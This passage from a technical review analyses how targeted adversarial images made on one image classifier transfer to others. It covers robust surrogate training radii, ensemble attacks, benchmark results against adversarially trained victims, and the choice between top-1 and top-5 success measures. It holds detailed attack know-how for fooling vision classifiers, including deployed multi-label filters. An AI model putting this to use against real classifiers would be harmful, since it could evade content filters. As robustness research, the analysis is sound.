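The cosines can be compared only within a row of the table. With the standard surrogate, CLIP has a cosine of 0.529 even though the class attack almost never works on it, while EfficientNet-B4 has a cosine of 0.085 and a class success rate of 39.6%. Some networks produce fairly similar features for any two images, so CLIP's high cosine does not necessarily mean that the perturbation transferred. The rise in CLIP's cosine from 0.529 to 0.613 is better evidence of transfer than the high value itself.

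Even within a row, a higher cosine does not always come with a more successful class attack. On NASNetLarge, the cosine is higher at radius 1 than at radius 0, but targeted success is two points lower.

The victim's cosine may also fall at large radii because the perturbed image from step 3 matches the target's features less closely on the surrogate itself. A surrogate with a radius of 5 is built to keep its features stable under perturbation. If this makes the match poorer, the victim's cosine will fall even when the two networks share as many features as before. The test assumes that the match is about equally good on every surrogate, but this can't be checked from the published cosines, which cover only the victims.

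The claim that standard networks share few features with one another is also based on a single standard surrogate. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so Springer and colleagues relied on networks that others had trained, and they used only ResNet-50. A standard DenseNet-121 might share more or fewer features with other standard networks.

Their repeat of the test on CIFAR-10 supports the main finding but not the difference between architectures. All ten victims, including ViT and CLIP, had their highest cosine at a radius of 0.03 or 0.05. ViT's cosine rose from 0.269 to 0.375 at radius 0.03, then fell to 0.134 at radius 1, a steeper fall than on any convolutional victim. The later peak for transformers on ImageNet may therefore depend on how those models were trained rather than on self-attention.

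The test is good evidence that perturbations from a slightly robust ResNet-50 carry over more of the representation. It remains a hypothesis that this happens because robust training discards non-robust features, first those specific to ResNet-50 and then shared ones.

### Smoothness against gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same curve without referring to features. They measure how smooth the surrogate's loss is around an image and how well its gradient agrees with the victim's. Their measure of smoothness is the largest eigenvalue, $\sigma$, of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. A smaller $\sigma$ means lower curvature and therefore a smoother loss.

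Adversarial training lowers $\sigma$. If the unaltered image is at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term vanishes, and the worst perturbation of length $\rho$ increases the loss by about

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\rho^2$$

Training against that perturbation therefore penalises curvature, more heavily as the radius grows. When the loss is smooth, the gradient changes little between nearby points, so the attack depends less on irregularities around a single image.

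Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness improved quickly at small radii and then levelled off, since the networks were already very smooth. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients fell steadily as the radius grew. Transfer should therefore rise while smoothness is improving quickly, then decline once smoothness levels off and similarity keeps falling. The researchers suggest that similarity falls because attacked images differ from ordinary photographs, so the surrogate in effect learns from different data than the victim did.

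They measured untargeted and targeted success on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNette, adversarially training the ResNet-50 surrogate raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 33.6% to 84.7% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Targeted success rose from 10.4% to 22.5% at 8/255 and stayed at 2.1% at 4/255. The benefit thus depends on the attack's budget as well as on the training radius. Because ImageNette has only ten classes, the absolute rates are weak evidence about full ImageNet.

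Two other training methods help to separate the factors. Label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels instead of full certainty in the true class, made the surrogate smoother but reduced gradient similarity a lot. Targeted success on VGG-16 at 16/255 fell to 4.0%, so smoothness alone is not enough. Input gradient regularisation penalises the size of the loss gradient during training:

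$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x_i,y_i)\rVert_2\Big]$$

It uses no attacked images, yet it reached 84.5%, about the same as adversarial training. The results varied widely between training runs, however. A good surrogate therefore doesn't have to be trained on attacked images.

This doesn't refute Springer and colleagues' account. A network with small gradients also resists small perturbations, so it may drop the same non-robust features. If a surrogate stops using a feature that the victim uses, the surrogate's gradient stops pointing along that feature, which lowers gradient similarity. The evidence on similarity is also less direct for targeted attacks, because Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss for the true class, while a targeted attack follows the gradient of the loss for the target class.

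### Later targeted tests at radius 0.01

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at an L2 radius of 0.01. It measured targeted success on full ImageNet classifiers, using the same images and budget as the Everywhere tests.

Their own contribution is a fine-tuning step at the end of an attack. After 160 ordinary rounds, it adjusts the image so that, in one internal layer of the surrogate, features that favour the target class become stronger and those that favour the true class become weaker. It then averages the images from the fine-tuning rounds, giving the latest the most weight, instead of keeping only the last one. The table shows the logit attack with fine-tuning and the same attack run for 200 rounds without it.

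| Victim | Standard surrogate | Radius 0.01 | Standard, with averaging | Radius 0.01, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 9.1% | 26.1% | 18.7% | 34.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16 | 61.9% | 55.9% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Even this very small radius nearly triples success on Inception-v3. On VGG-16, however, the slightly robust surrogate does worse. The same happened with four of the five attacks in the study, so the result for the logit loss is unlikely to be chance. By contrast, Springer and colleagues found that a little robustness helps on every convolutional victim. The two studies used different versions of the attack and, very likely, different trained copies of VGG-16, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal.

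In their paper on the Everywhere attack, Zeng and colleagues extended the comparison to a transformer, Swin. Targeted success with the logit loss rose from 13.4% to 23.2% with the slightly robust surrogate. The two papers share authors and many baseline figures, so they count as a single replication. Both used a radius of 0.01, a tenth of the best radius Springer and colleagues found for convolutional victims, so neither tests that peak.

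The Everywhere results also show that the benefit shrinks as the attack improves. Over the same four victims, the slightly robust surrogate raised average success from 38.6% to 46.0% for the logit attack, from 60.9% to 64.9% for clean feature mixup, and only from 69.8% to 71.2% for clean feature mixup with Everywhere, the strongest combination. Better attacks and slightly robust surrogates probably both make the perturbation less dependent on details that only the surrogate uses.

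### Thirty-six models, but untargeted

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, covers far more architectures, but all its attacks are untargeted. It adversarially trained 36 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested transfer on a subset. The surrogates were DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-Tiny, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The victims were eight larger networks, also in both versions, tested on 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255. The paper reports the victim's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

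On the standard victims, average accuracy was about 78% on the unaltered images. Attacks from standard surrogates reduced it to 32.9%, and attacks from adversarially trained surrogates reduced it to 26.6%. The difference between the two types of surrogate was much larger on adversarially trained victims.

Of the 32 pairs with a standard victim, 27 favoured the adversarially trained surrogate. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family:

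| Surrogate | Victim | Accuracy, standard surrogate | Accuracy, adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | ViT-Base | 33.9% | 39.5% |

These reversals fit the idea that adversarial training discards non-robust features. A target model closely related to the surrogate is likely to use many of the same non-robust features, so attacking them helps transfer. A surrogate that has discarded them loses that advantage.

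*Defense That Attacks* offers its own evidence about features, using maps of the pixels that most influence a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the standard DenseNet-121 relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. These maps illustrate the explanation, but a few example images aren't enough to establish it.

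The study used only one training radius, an L-infinity bound of 2/255, so its results can't be used to find the best radius. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 2/255 has an L2 length of about 3. This is well above the L2 radius at which targeted success peaked for Springer and colleagues, although the two kinds of radius are not directly equivalent. The study's surrogates are also the only ones in these ImageNet-scale comparisons that aren't ResNets, so whether a slightly robust DenseNet or transformer would produce better targeted images is still untested.

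## Do targeted attacks carry over to adversarially trained networks?

Targeted adversarial images made on a standard surrogate hardly ever work on an adversarially trained victim. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the L2T attack reaches the target class for 80.5% of images on a standard VGG-16, but for only 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained surrogates do better against such victims, though most of the evidence comes from untargeted attacks.

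### Two kinds of adversarial training

Papers apply the term "adversarially trained" to networks that resist quite different things. In its strong form, adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation within the training radius, using an attack of several steps on the network's current weights. Springer and colleagues, for example, used seven steps for their CIFAR-10 networks. This is expensive on ImageNet, and a cheaper form takes one step of the full radius $\rho$:

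$$x' = x + \rho\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The cheap form can lead to gradient masking. The network learns to distort its own gradient near the training images, so that the single step points in a useless direction, but it doesn't become more resistant to other perturbations. An image computed on a different network avoids the distortion altogether. Ensemble adversarial training was a response to this problem. It takes some of the gradients from other networks, whose weights $\theta_j$ stay fixed:

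$$x' = x + \rho\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta_j, x, y)\right)$$

Training this way exposes a network to many transferred single-step attacks, and the network resists similar ones. But the training doesn't include a search for the worst perturbation within the radius, so an attacker who has the network's weights can usually still find one by taking several steps.

A targeted attack's success on an ensemble-trained victim does not show that it would succeed on a network with strong adversarial training. An attack with 300 iterations, momentum and random resizing produces perturbations unlike the single-step ones used in the ensemble-trained victim's training, and may succeed just because they are unfamiliar. Strong adversarial training makes a network rely less on any feature that a perturbation within the radius could flip, no matter which surrogate the perturbation comes from.

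Research on transfer has often used victims trained on single-step attacks, the weaker defense, or no defended victims. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the experiments behind ten theories of why attacks transfer. Three used victims trained on single-step attacks, two used victims trained on iterative attacks, and five used no defended victims. The paper also describes early experiments by Papernot and others, in which training on small perturbations led to gradient masking, which an attacker could get around by doubling the perturbation budget. Training on larger perturbations improved robustness.

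### Targeted attacks on victims with a radius of 3

Springer and colleagues tested their targeted images on ImageNet networks with strong adversarial training at an L2 radius of 3. Images made with a standard ResNet-50 did not transfer to these networks, but targeted success rose substantially as the surrogate's adversarial training radius increased.

The standard surrogate failed despite a large budget. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, for a total L2 length of about 24, or eight times the victims' radius of 3. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by only about 2.

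Errors on clean images can't explain the rise either. The target classes were random, so a victim that misclassifies 40% of clean images would assign the target class to only about 0.04% of them by accident, which is less than one image in the set of 1,000. Springer and colleagues plotted the actual clean baseline beside the success rates as a check.

The feature hypothesis from their tests on standard victims would explain both results. An attack on a standard surrogate would mainly change non-robust features, which a robust victim does not use, while an attack on a more robust surrogate would have to change features that the victim still uses.

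An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained therefore has to compromise on the surrogate's training radius. With the logit loss, a radius of about 0.1 is best against standard convolutional victims, but a larger one works better against robust victims. A surrogate trained with a radius of 1 still beats a standard surrogate on eight of the ten standard victims for which the paper gives exact rates. However, these results all come from ResNet-50 surrogates, and the robust victims were all trained with the same radius.

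### Twenty-four attacks near zero

The 2026 benchmark tests far more attacks, but not with adversarially trained surrogates. It gives top-1 targeted results for 25 attacks at a budget of 16/255, most of them from a standard ResNet-50. On the adversarially trained victim, which the tables call AT, 24 of the 25 reach the target class for between 0.0% and 0.3% of images. These are the results for some of the attacks that do well on standard victims, together with the one exception, OPS:

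| Attack | VGG-16 | Visformer | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 80.5% | 93.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 72.6% | 0.2% |
| Clean feature mixup | 54.2% | 63.7% | 0.2% |
| M3D (a trained generator) | 89.2% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| SASD-WS (a retrained surrogate) | 82.2% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| MBA (several versions of a surrogate) | 85.3% | 68.5% | 0.3% |
| OPS | 19.7% | 34.3% | 45.2% |

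A rate of 0.3% is three images out of 1,000, so the small differences in the last column are not meaningful. Methods that made a large difference on standard victims give no visible advantage here.

The OPS result is hard to believe. OPS is weaker than L2T on every standard victim, yet it appears to reach the target class far more often on the adversarially trained network than on VGG-16. It also scores 36.3% on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the image, where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.4%. Both figures are in the range of the benchmark's untargeted rates, so this part of the row may count any wrong class as a success. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the exception, and write that all the attacks have limited effect on the defences. The 45.2% result needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

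### The 40% that is mostly clean error

The benchmark's untargeted results seem to contradict the targeted ones. Plain I-FGSM has an untargeted success rate of 39.7% on the adversarially trained network and 7.5% on ViT, so the adversarially trained network appears about five times easier to fool. Most of the other untargeted attacks also score close to 40% on it, whether they are strong or weak on standard victims.

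The likely reason is that adversarially trained networks misclassify many unaltered images. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the victim's answer differs from the true label, so clean errors count too. If a victim gets a share $e$ of unaltered images wrong, and the attack overturns a share $s$ of its correct answers without correcting any errors, the untargeted rate is

$$U = e + (1-e)\,s$$

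If the clean error is 38%, the 39.7% untargeted rate for I-FGSM would mean that the attack overturned less than 3% of the correct answers. The 38% is a guess, but a plausible one, because one weak generator attack has an untargeted rate of only 38.4%. The near-zero targeted rates and the 40% untargeted rate would then both indicate that most attacks barely affect the network.

One untargeted attack, the distribution relevant attack (DRA), clearly does more, scoring 70.8% on the adversarially trained victim. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images in each class. The victim already misclassifies 38% of clean images, so the attack would be flipping about half of the answers it otherwise gets right. As in the tests by Springer and colleagues, changing the surrogate's training helped where changing the attack did not. The benchmark has no targeted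 result for DRA.

Low clean accuracy affects targeted success rates much less, because a misclassified clean image is seldom assigned the target class. It does matter when a study discards images that the victim misclassifies. This might remove a third or more of the images for a robust victim, but far fewer for a standard one. The two success rates would then be measured on different sets of images, and the robust victim's set would probably be easier to classify.

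### Robust surrogates against current defences

Djilani and colleagues compare standard and robust surrogates on several of the strongest defended networks on RobustBench. This public leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that use the victim's own weights. All the attacks in the comparison are untargeted. An attack succeeds if it changes the victim's prediction for the unaltered image, so an error on that image doesn't count by itself.

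The surrogates are two WideResNet-101-2 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. The test uses 5,000 ImageNet validation images, and the attacks below run for ten rounds at a budget of 4/255. GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections in each round to imitate attacking many networks. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves copies during that training and attacks them. Each table cell gives untargeted success from the standard surrogate, then from the adversarially trained one.

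| Victim | MI | DI | GHOST | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 51.6 / 16.0% | 66.0 / 15.3% | 49.4 / 18.0% | 87.4 / 81.3% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 1.0 / 12.4% | 1.5 / 13.8% | 1.1 / 14.2% | 2.2 / 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.6 / 9.7% | 0.9 / 9.7% | 0.5 / 9.2% | 1.1 / 1.6% |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.5 / 8.9% | 0.9 / 8.7% | 0.5 / 8.2% | 1.1 / 1.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 2.0 / 7.6% | 2.8 / 7.1% | 1.7 / 6.7% | 2.6 / 4.9% |

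Robust surrogates raise GHOST's untargeted success on the robust Swin-L from 0.53% to 8.16%, a factor of about fifteen. The largest relative gain in the table is GHOST's on ConvNeXt-L, from 0.48% to 9.23%, a factor of about nineteen. Across all eleven attacks, two of which also query the victim, robust surrogates raise success by an average of about 6.5 points on the four defended victims and lower it by about 35 points on the standard ResNet-50.

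Even the improved rates are well below what an attacker with the victim's weights can achieve. AutoAttack succeeds on 26.0% of images against the same Swin-L. The 8.16% is an untargeted rate, and Djilani and colleagues did not measure how often a chosen class would come first. Targeted success can't exceed the share of images whose predicted class changes, unless some unaltered images are already classified as the target. A targeted version of this attack would probably do worse than 8.16%, since it would have to produce one particular class.

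The last victim in the table combines a robust network with a standard one. It is slightly more robust than Swin-L to AutoAttack, but MI, DI and GHOST attacks from a standard surrogate succeed against it three to four times as often as against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to its standard component, which resembles the attackers' usual surrogates.

Djilani and colleagues also compared the surrogates' and victims' gradients for the true class on 1,000 images. Robust victims' gradients were more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. Because the gradients were for the true class, this comparison supports an explanation of untargeted transfer more directly than one of targeted transfer. Zheng and colleagues likewise found better transfer between networks trained in the same way,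 and suggest that such networks attend to similar frequencies in the image.

### Why robust surrogates did worse on a standard ResNet-50

The losses on the standard ResNet-50 seem to conflict with the finding that slightly robust surrogates help against standard victims. But the surrogates were robust to very different degrees. An L-infinity radius of $\rho$ allows an L2 length of up to $\rho\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of colour values. For a 224 by 224 image, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388, which puts the training radii on a common scale:

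| Surrogate | Stated training radius | L2 length of an evenly spread perturbation | Change per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 best suited to standard convolutional victims | L2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Most robust ResNet-50 in the same study | L2, 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| WideResNet-101-2 in *RobustBlack* | L-infinity, 4/255 or 8/255 | 6.1 or 12.2 | 4 or 8 |

The last row has two values because RobustBench ranks ImageNet networks at 4/255, whereas Djilani and colleagues write at one point that the defences were designed for 8/255. Either value is at least sixty times the radius that worked best for Springer and colleagues, and larger than any they tried. With the logit loss, the success of their attacks on standard convolutional victims was already falling at much smaller radii. Both results could therefore lie on a single curve of attack success against radius.

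The conversion holds only for evenly spread perturbations. An L2 radius of 0.1 also allows a single colour value to change by about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the 4 allowed by an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

The attack's perturbation budget probably matters as well. Springer and colleagues used 16/255, far beyond what their slightly robust surrogate could resist. Djilani and colleagues used 4/255, about the size their robust surrogate was trained to withstand. Their GHOST versions of that surrogate still classified 51.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack. For about half the images, then, even a strong attack could not fool the surrogate, and the attacked images are unlikely to fool other models.

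The LGV results fit this explanation. After LGV's extra training, the versions of the robust surrogate had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so LGV was crafting its examples on networks that had lost their measured robustness. This would explain why it did almost as well as usual on the standard ResNet-50 and gained so little on the robust victims.

*Defense That Attacks* suggests that a fairly large training radius is not always harmful. Its surrogates, trained with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, outperformed standard ones against most standard victims at a budget of 16/255, though those attacks were also untargeted. Using the robust WideResNet-101-2 to attack the standard ResNet-50 at 16/255 would help separate the effect of the budget from that of the radius, but Djilani and colleagues raised the budget only for their standard surrogates.

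### When the budget exceeds the victim's radius

Standard surrogates remain ineffective when the budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255. Untargeted success with MI rises from 1.7% to 11.2% on the robust ResNet-50 and from 0.6% to 3.4% on Swin-L. TI, the most successful attack that sends no queries, reaches 18.0% and 6.8% on these models at the larger budget. Running these attacks for 50 rounds instead of ten adds less than three percentage points on the ResNet-50, so the short runs don't explain the low rates. Targeted success rates near zero are unsurprising when so few predictions change at all.

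The pure transfer attacks miss many harmful perturbations that exist at 16/255, so their low success rates don't show that the victims are robust at that budget. TREMBA, a hybrid attack that uses surrogates to guide its queries to the victim, succeeds on 32.7% of images against the same ResNet-50 at 16/255, compared with 3.6% at 4/255.

Adversarial training is meant to protect a network against perturbations within the training radius, so a successful attack beyond that radius does not show that the training failed. Springer and colleagues reached the target class on victims trained with a radius of 3, although they allowed perturbations up to eight times that long. This shows that features carry over between robust networks, but it is weak evidence about targeted attacks within the victims' radius. Djilani and colleagues kept to RobustBench's limit of 4/255 when they compared surrogates,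 but their attacks were untargeted.

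## What does top-5 success show when top-1 success is near zero?

Even when top-1 success is near zero, top-5 success can show which attacks move the target class up the victim model's ranking. But it can also include images that the victim still classifies correctly, and images whose target class was already in the top five before the attack.

### Why ImageNet allows five answers

An ImageNet photograph has one official label but may show several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the competition let entrants name five classes so that they would not be penalised for naming an object that was in the picture but not in the label. Allowing five answers also reduces the penalty for confusing closely related classes. An entrant that ranks "golden retriever" first and "Labrador retriever" second for a photograph of a Labrador makes a top-1 error but no top-5 error.

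Neither reason applies to a targeted attack with a small perturbation budget. A victim model that ranks "teapot" fourth for an altered photograph of a retriever has not detected an unlabeled teapot, and "teapot" is not a near miss for any breed of dog. Both reasons do apply to untargeted attacks. Under top-1 scoring, an untargeted attack succeeds if the top prediction changes from one breed of retriever to another, or from the dog to the ball in its mouth. Requiring the true class to leave the top five excludes many of these cases.

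Liu and colleagues scored the same images by both top-1 and top-5, which shows how much the top-5 criterion raises the measured success rate of targeted attacks and lowers that of untargeted ones. Each rate in this table is an average over the 20 pairs of different networks, with 100 images per pair.

| Attack from a single surrogate | RMSD | Top-1 success | Top-5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | about 23 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
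| Targeted | about 31 | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Untargeted | about 23 | 79.7% | 57.8% |
| Untargeted | 1.2 to 1.6 | 7.9% | 0.3% |

At an RMSD of about 23, scoring by top-5 instead of top-1 nearly triples the targeted transfer rate and cuts the untargeted rate by more than a quarter. With the faintest perturbations, the same change reduces untargeted successes from 158 to five in 2,000 trials. Even on the surrogate used to generate them, 15% to 25% of those images kept the true class in the top five.

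Raising the RMSD from about 23 to about 31 left top-1 success almost unchanged, at 31 and 30 hits. Top-5 success did not rise either, going from 87 to 83 hits, so it is unlikely that the target class was moving up the victims' rankings without yet reaching first place.

Top-5 success also shows the effect of a shared architecture more clearly. At the lower RMSD, the target class reached the top five in 51 of 600 trials between two ResNets (8.5%), compared with 36 of 1,400 trials for all other pairs (2.6%). The top-1 counts, 15 of 600 and 16 of 1,400, differ in the same direction but much less clearly. All the pairs use the same 100 photographs, so the trials are not independent, but the top-5 difference is large enough to take seriously.

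### Attacking four networks to reach a fifth

Liu and colleagues obtained much higher targeted transfer by attacking several networks at once. They left out each of their five networks in turn, computed images on the other four, and tested them on the one left out. If $p^{(i)}_t(x')$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the target class, the attack minimises

$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\,p^{(i)}_t(x')\right)$$

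with all four weights $\alpha_i$ equal to 1/4. In each of 100 rounds, they computed an Adam update for each network and added the sum of the four to the image.

| Network left out | Top-1 success | Top-5 success | Top-5 divided by top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 1.9 |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 2.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 2.9 |

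Ensemble attacks average 32.4% top-1 success, compared with 1.5% for single surrogates at about the same RMSD, so the increase comes from the extra networks rather than a larger perturbation. Success is highest against the three ResNets, and the ensemble used against each one still contained the other two.

Even the networks under attack rank the target class just below first for many images. Depending on the network, the target came first for 63% to 99% of images, but it was in the top five for at least 99% on all four. This happens because the loss depends only on the target's average probability across the networks. If three networks give the target a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.1, the average is still 0.74, although the fourth probably ranks another class first.

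No fixed factor converts a top-1 rate into a top-5 rate. Top-5 success also counts images with the target at ranks 2 to 5, and the top-1 rate doesn't determine their share. Multiplying the 38% top-1 rate on ResNet-152 by 2.8, the average factor for single surrogates, would give more than 100%. The factor also varies between single-surrogate pairs. Images made on ResNet-152 had a top-1 success rate of 2% and a top-5 rate of 11% on ResNet-101, but both rates were 1% on GoogLeNet.

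The untargeted ensemble results show the asymmetry again. On the network left out, average success was 97.2% by top-1 and 86.0% by top-5.

### The carrier attack of 2026

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues relied on top-5 success for nearly all their transfer results. Their attack uses the image generator FLUX to produce a picture of a particular subject, such as one specific dog, with a second object, the carrier, in the background. The carrier gives the attack something to alter other than the subject. The attack is not limited to small perturbations.

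A target carrier is an actual object of the target class. A non-target carrier only resembles one, such as a minivan when the target class is "ambulance". A third, hybrid type was meant to combine the two, but the generator often failed to produce it. There are three versions of the attack:

- CRA pastes the subject onto a generated background that contains the carrier, then attacks the finished picture.
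- CIRA repaints the background around the subject to add the carrier, then attacks the finished picture.
- JIA attacks while it repaints the background.

Twenty subjects and 30 target classes give 600 combinations. The surrogate is ResNet-50, and the five victims are ResNet-101, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. The table leaves out the hybrid carriers and includes two baselines without a carrier.

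| Attack | Carrier | ResNet-50, top-1 | ResNet-50, top-5 | Five victims, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based | none | 93.3% | 98.0% | 2.2% |
| NatADiff, adapted | none | 31.8% | 45.7% | 19.3% |
| CRA | non-target | 96.5% | 99.5% | 7.2% |
| CRA | target | 98.0% | 99.7% | 34.2% |
| CIRA | non-target | 95.0% | 98.5% | 3.0% |
| CIRA | target | 99.7% | 99.8% | 52.1% |
| JIA | non-target | 29.7% | 55.8% | 5.1% |
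| JIA | target | 74.2% | 90.7% | 55.1% |

Top-5 transfer, averaged over the two types of carrier, is 20.73% for CRA, 27.57% for CIRA and 30.08% for JIA. These averages describe neither type well. CIRA's 27.57%, for example, is the mean of 3.00% for one type and 52.13% for the other.

Jiang and colleagues report top-1 transfer only for the concept-based baseline, where it is 0.20% (six hits in 3,000 trials), compared with 2.17% (65 hits) for top-5 transfer. Readers therefore can't tell how often the carrier attacks made the target class a victim model's top prediction. The paper also derives a lower bound on the probability of top-1 transfer and presents the rising top-5 rates as consistent with it, but top-5 success could rise without any change in top-1 success.

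The paper's only stated reason for using top-5, given where it defines a success measure for the surrogate, is that some subjects have no exact ImageNet class, so a single predicted class describes the image less well. This is a good reason to check the top five classes for the subject, but a weaker reason to check them for the target, since all 30 targets are ImageNet classes. A subject without a good match, such as the poop emoji in the test set, may even make top-5 success easier, because no class clearly fits and the target can reach fifth place with a lower score.

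The papers that introduced the two baselines both define an adversarial image by the classifier's top prediction. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) requires that prediction to be the target class. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) calls an image adversarial if the classifier's label differs from that of a perfect human judge, although its method steers the image toward a chosen class. The top-5 rates in the table are for versions of both attacks that Jiang and colleagues built on FLUX.

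Measuring success by top-1 or top-5 can change how two attacks compare. On ResNet-50, the adapted NatADiff and JIA with a non-target carrier have about equal top-1 success, at 31.8% and 29.7%, but JIA's top-5 success is ten percentage points higher.

### Images that succeed before the attack

Jiang and colleagues ran the five victims on the images before the attack to see how often they recognised the carrier. Averaged over the three versions, the target class was already in the top five for 1.3% of images with a non-target carrier and 35.9% of those with a target carrier. After the attack, the average for target carriers was 47.1%, only about 11 points higher.

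ImageNet's original reason for allowing five answers applies here, because the picture contains two objects and the victim's top five can include both. Before the attack, the subject's class was in the victims' top five for 84% of the images with a target carrier. Also including the carrier's class is then correct. In a human evaluation, annotators chose the subject over the target as the main content of 5,398 of 5,400 attacked images. This confirms that the carrier stays secondary, but the annotators may still have seen it.

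The paper's conditional rate, $Q$, leaves out the images that met the criterion before the attack:

$$Q=\frac{\#\{i:\ \text{rank before}>5\ \text{and}\ \text{rank after}\le 5\}}{\#\{i:\ \text{rank before}>5\}}$$

Over both types of carrier, it is 16.71% for CRA, 23.15% for CIRA and 26.15% for JIA. The conditional rate counts the images on which the target enters the top five, but not those on which it drops out. If $c$ is the clean baseline and $r$ is the share of images already meeting the criterion that still meet it after the attack, then

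$$S_5=(1-c)\,Q+c\,r$$

Averaged over the three versions and both carriers, $S_5$ is 26.1% and $c$ is 18.6%. If the attack never removed the target class from a victim's top five, $Q$ would be about 9% to 11%, depending on how the carriers are averaged, but the reported values of $Q$ average 22%. Either the attack removed the target from the top five on many images that began with it there, or the published averages cover different sets of images. Removing the target would be odd for an attack meant to promote it, though an attack that regenerates the whole picture could also damage the carrier.

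The attack may account for little of even the concept-based baseline's 2.17%, which is 13 of the 600 combinations per victim. The subjects include a candle, a teapot and a remote-controlled car, and the target classes include "matchstick", "coffee mug" and "pickup", so a few pairs could meet the criterion without any attack. The paper gives no baseline for images without a carrier. The closest figure is the 1.3% for non-target carriers, and subtracting it would leave less than one percentage point attributable to the attack.

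The adapted NatADiff also lacks a clean baseline, and the omission matters more here. Collins and colleagues designed the method to add features of the target class to the image, because they found that natural misclassified images often contain such features. In the adapted version, a segmentation model detected the intended subject in both the clean and the attacked image for only 409 of 600 pairs. In 157 of the other 191, the subject was missing from the clean image. Jiang and colleagues show images meant to depict candles that look more like the target class even with the attack switched off. Some of the 19.3% top-5 transfer may therefore come from visible features of the target class.

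Small-budget attacks also need a clean baseline, which depends on how the researcher chooses targets. A target drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes is in the victim's top five at most 0.5% of the time, whatever the image. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the baseline is zero for top-1 but not necessarily for top-5, although their hand-picked targets make a high top-5 baseline unlikely. Zhao and colleagues ran one test in which the target is the second-ranked class of the original image. A top-5 criterion would make no sense for that test, because on the network that supplied the ranking, every image would count as a success before the attack began.

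### When the victim's answer does not change

The main objection to top-5 success is that an attack can achieve it without changing the victim model's decision. A system that acts only on the first class behaves the same whether the target class, "teapot", is ranked second or 900th. An attack with a top-5 rate of 30% and a top-1 rate of zero never achieves its goal against such a system.

Reporting the untargeted error rate $U$ for the same images would show part of what happened. Among the images with the target at ranks 2 to 5, the victim gives a wrong answer on at most $U-S_1$ of all attacked images, because $S_1$ already accounts for the rest of the errors. The share of attacked images that count as top-5 successes although the victim classifies them correctly is therefore at least

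$$(S_5-S_1)-(U-S_1)=S_5-U$$

Suppose $S_5$ is 30% and $U$ is 12%. Then at least 18% of the attacked images count as top-5 successes even though the victim still classifies them correctly. If $U$ is larger than $S_5$, the bound gives no information, and the only way to find out how many such images there are is to check each one.

The main argument for reporting top-5 success is that top-1 success discards information. An attack that moves the target class from rank 700 to rank 4 has a large effect on the victim, but it gets the same top-1 score as an attack that does nothing. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 24 attacks have near-zero top-1 rates on the adversarially trained victim. Top-5 rates might show whether some of them come closer than others, which would help someone developing an attack or testing a defence.

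A target class that reaches the top 5 may still be far from first place. The top class may have a probability of 0.99, leaving the target in fourth place with almost none. A top-5 rate also doesn't distinguish between an attack that raised the target's logit and one that mainly lowered the logits of the classes above it. Top-5 success is good evidence that the attack changed the victim's ranking, especially when the clean baseline is low, but weak evidence about what a stronger attack would achieve.

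### Services that return several labels

Some classifiers return several labels, and an application may act on any of them. A photo search might file a picture under every label, and a content filter might block a picture if any of its labels is forbidden. An attacker targeting such an application only needs to get the target label into the list, even if it never ranks first.

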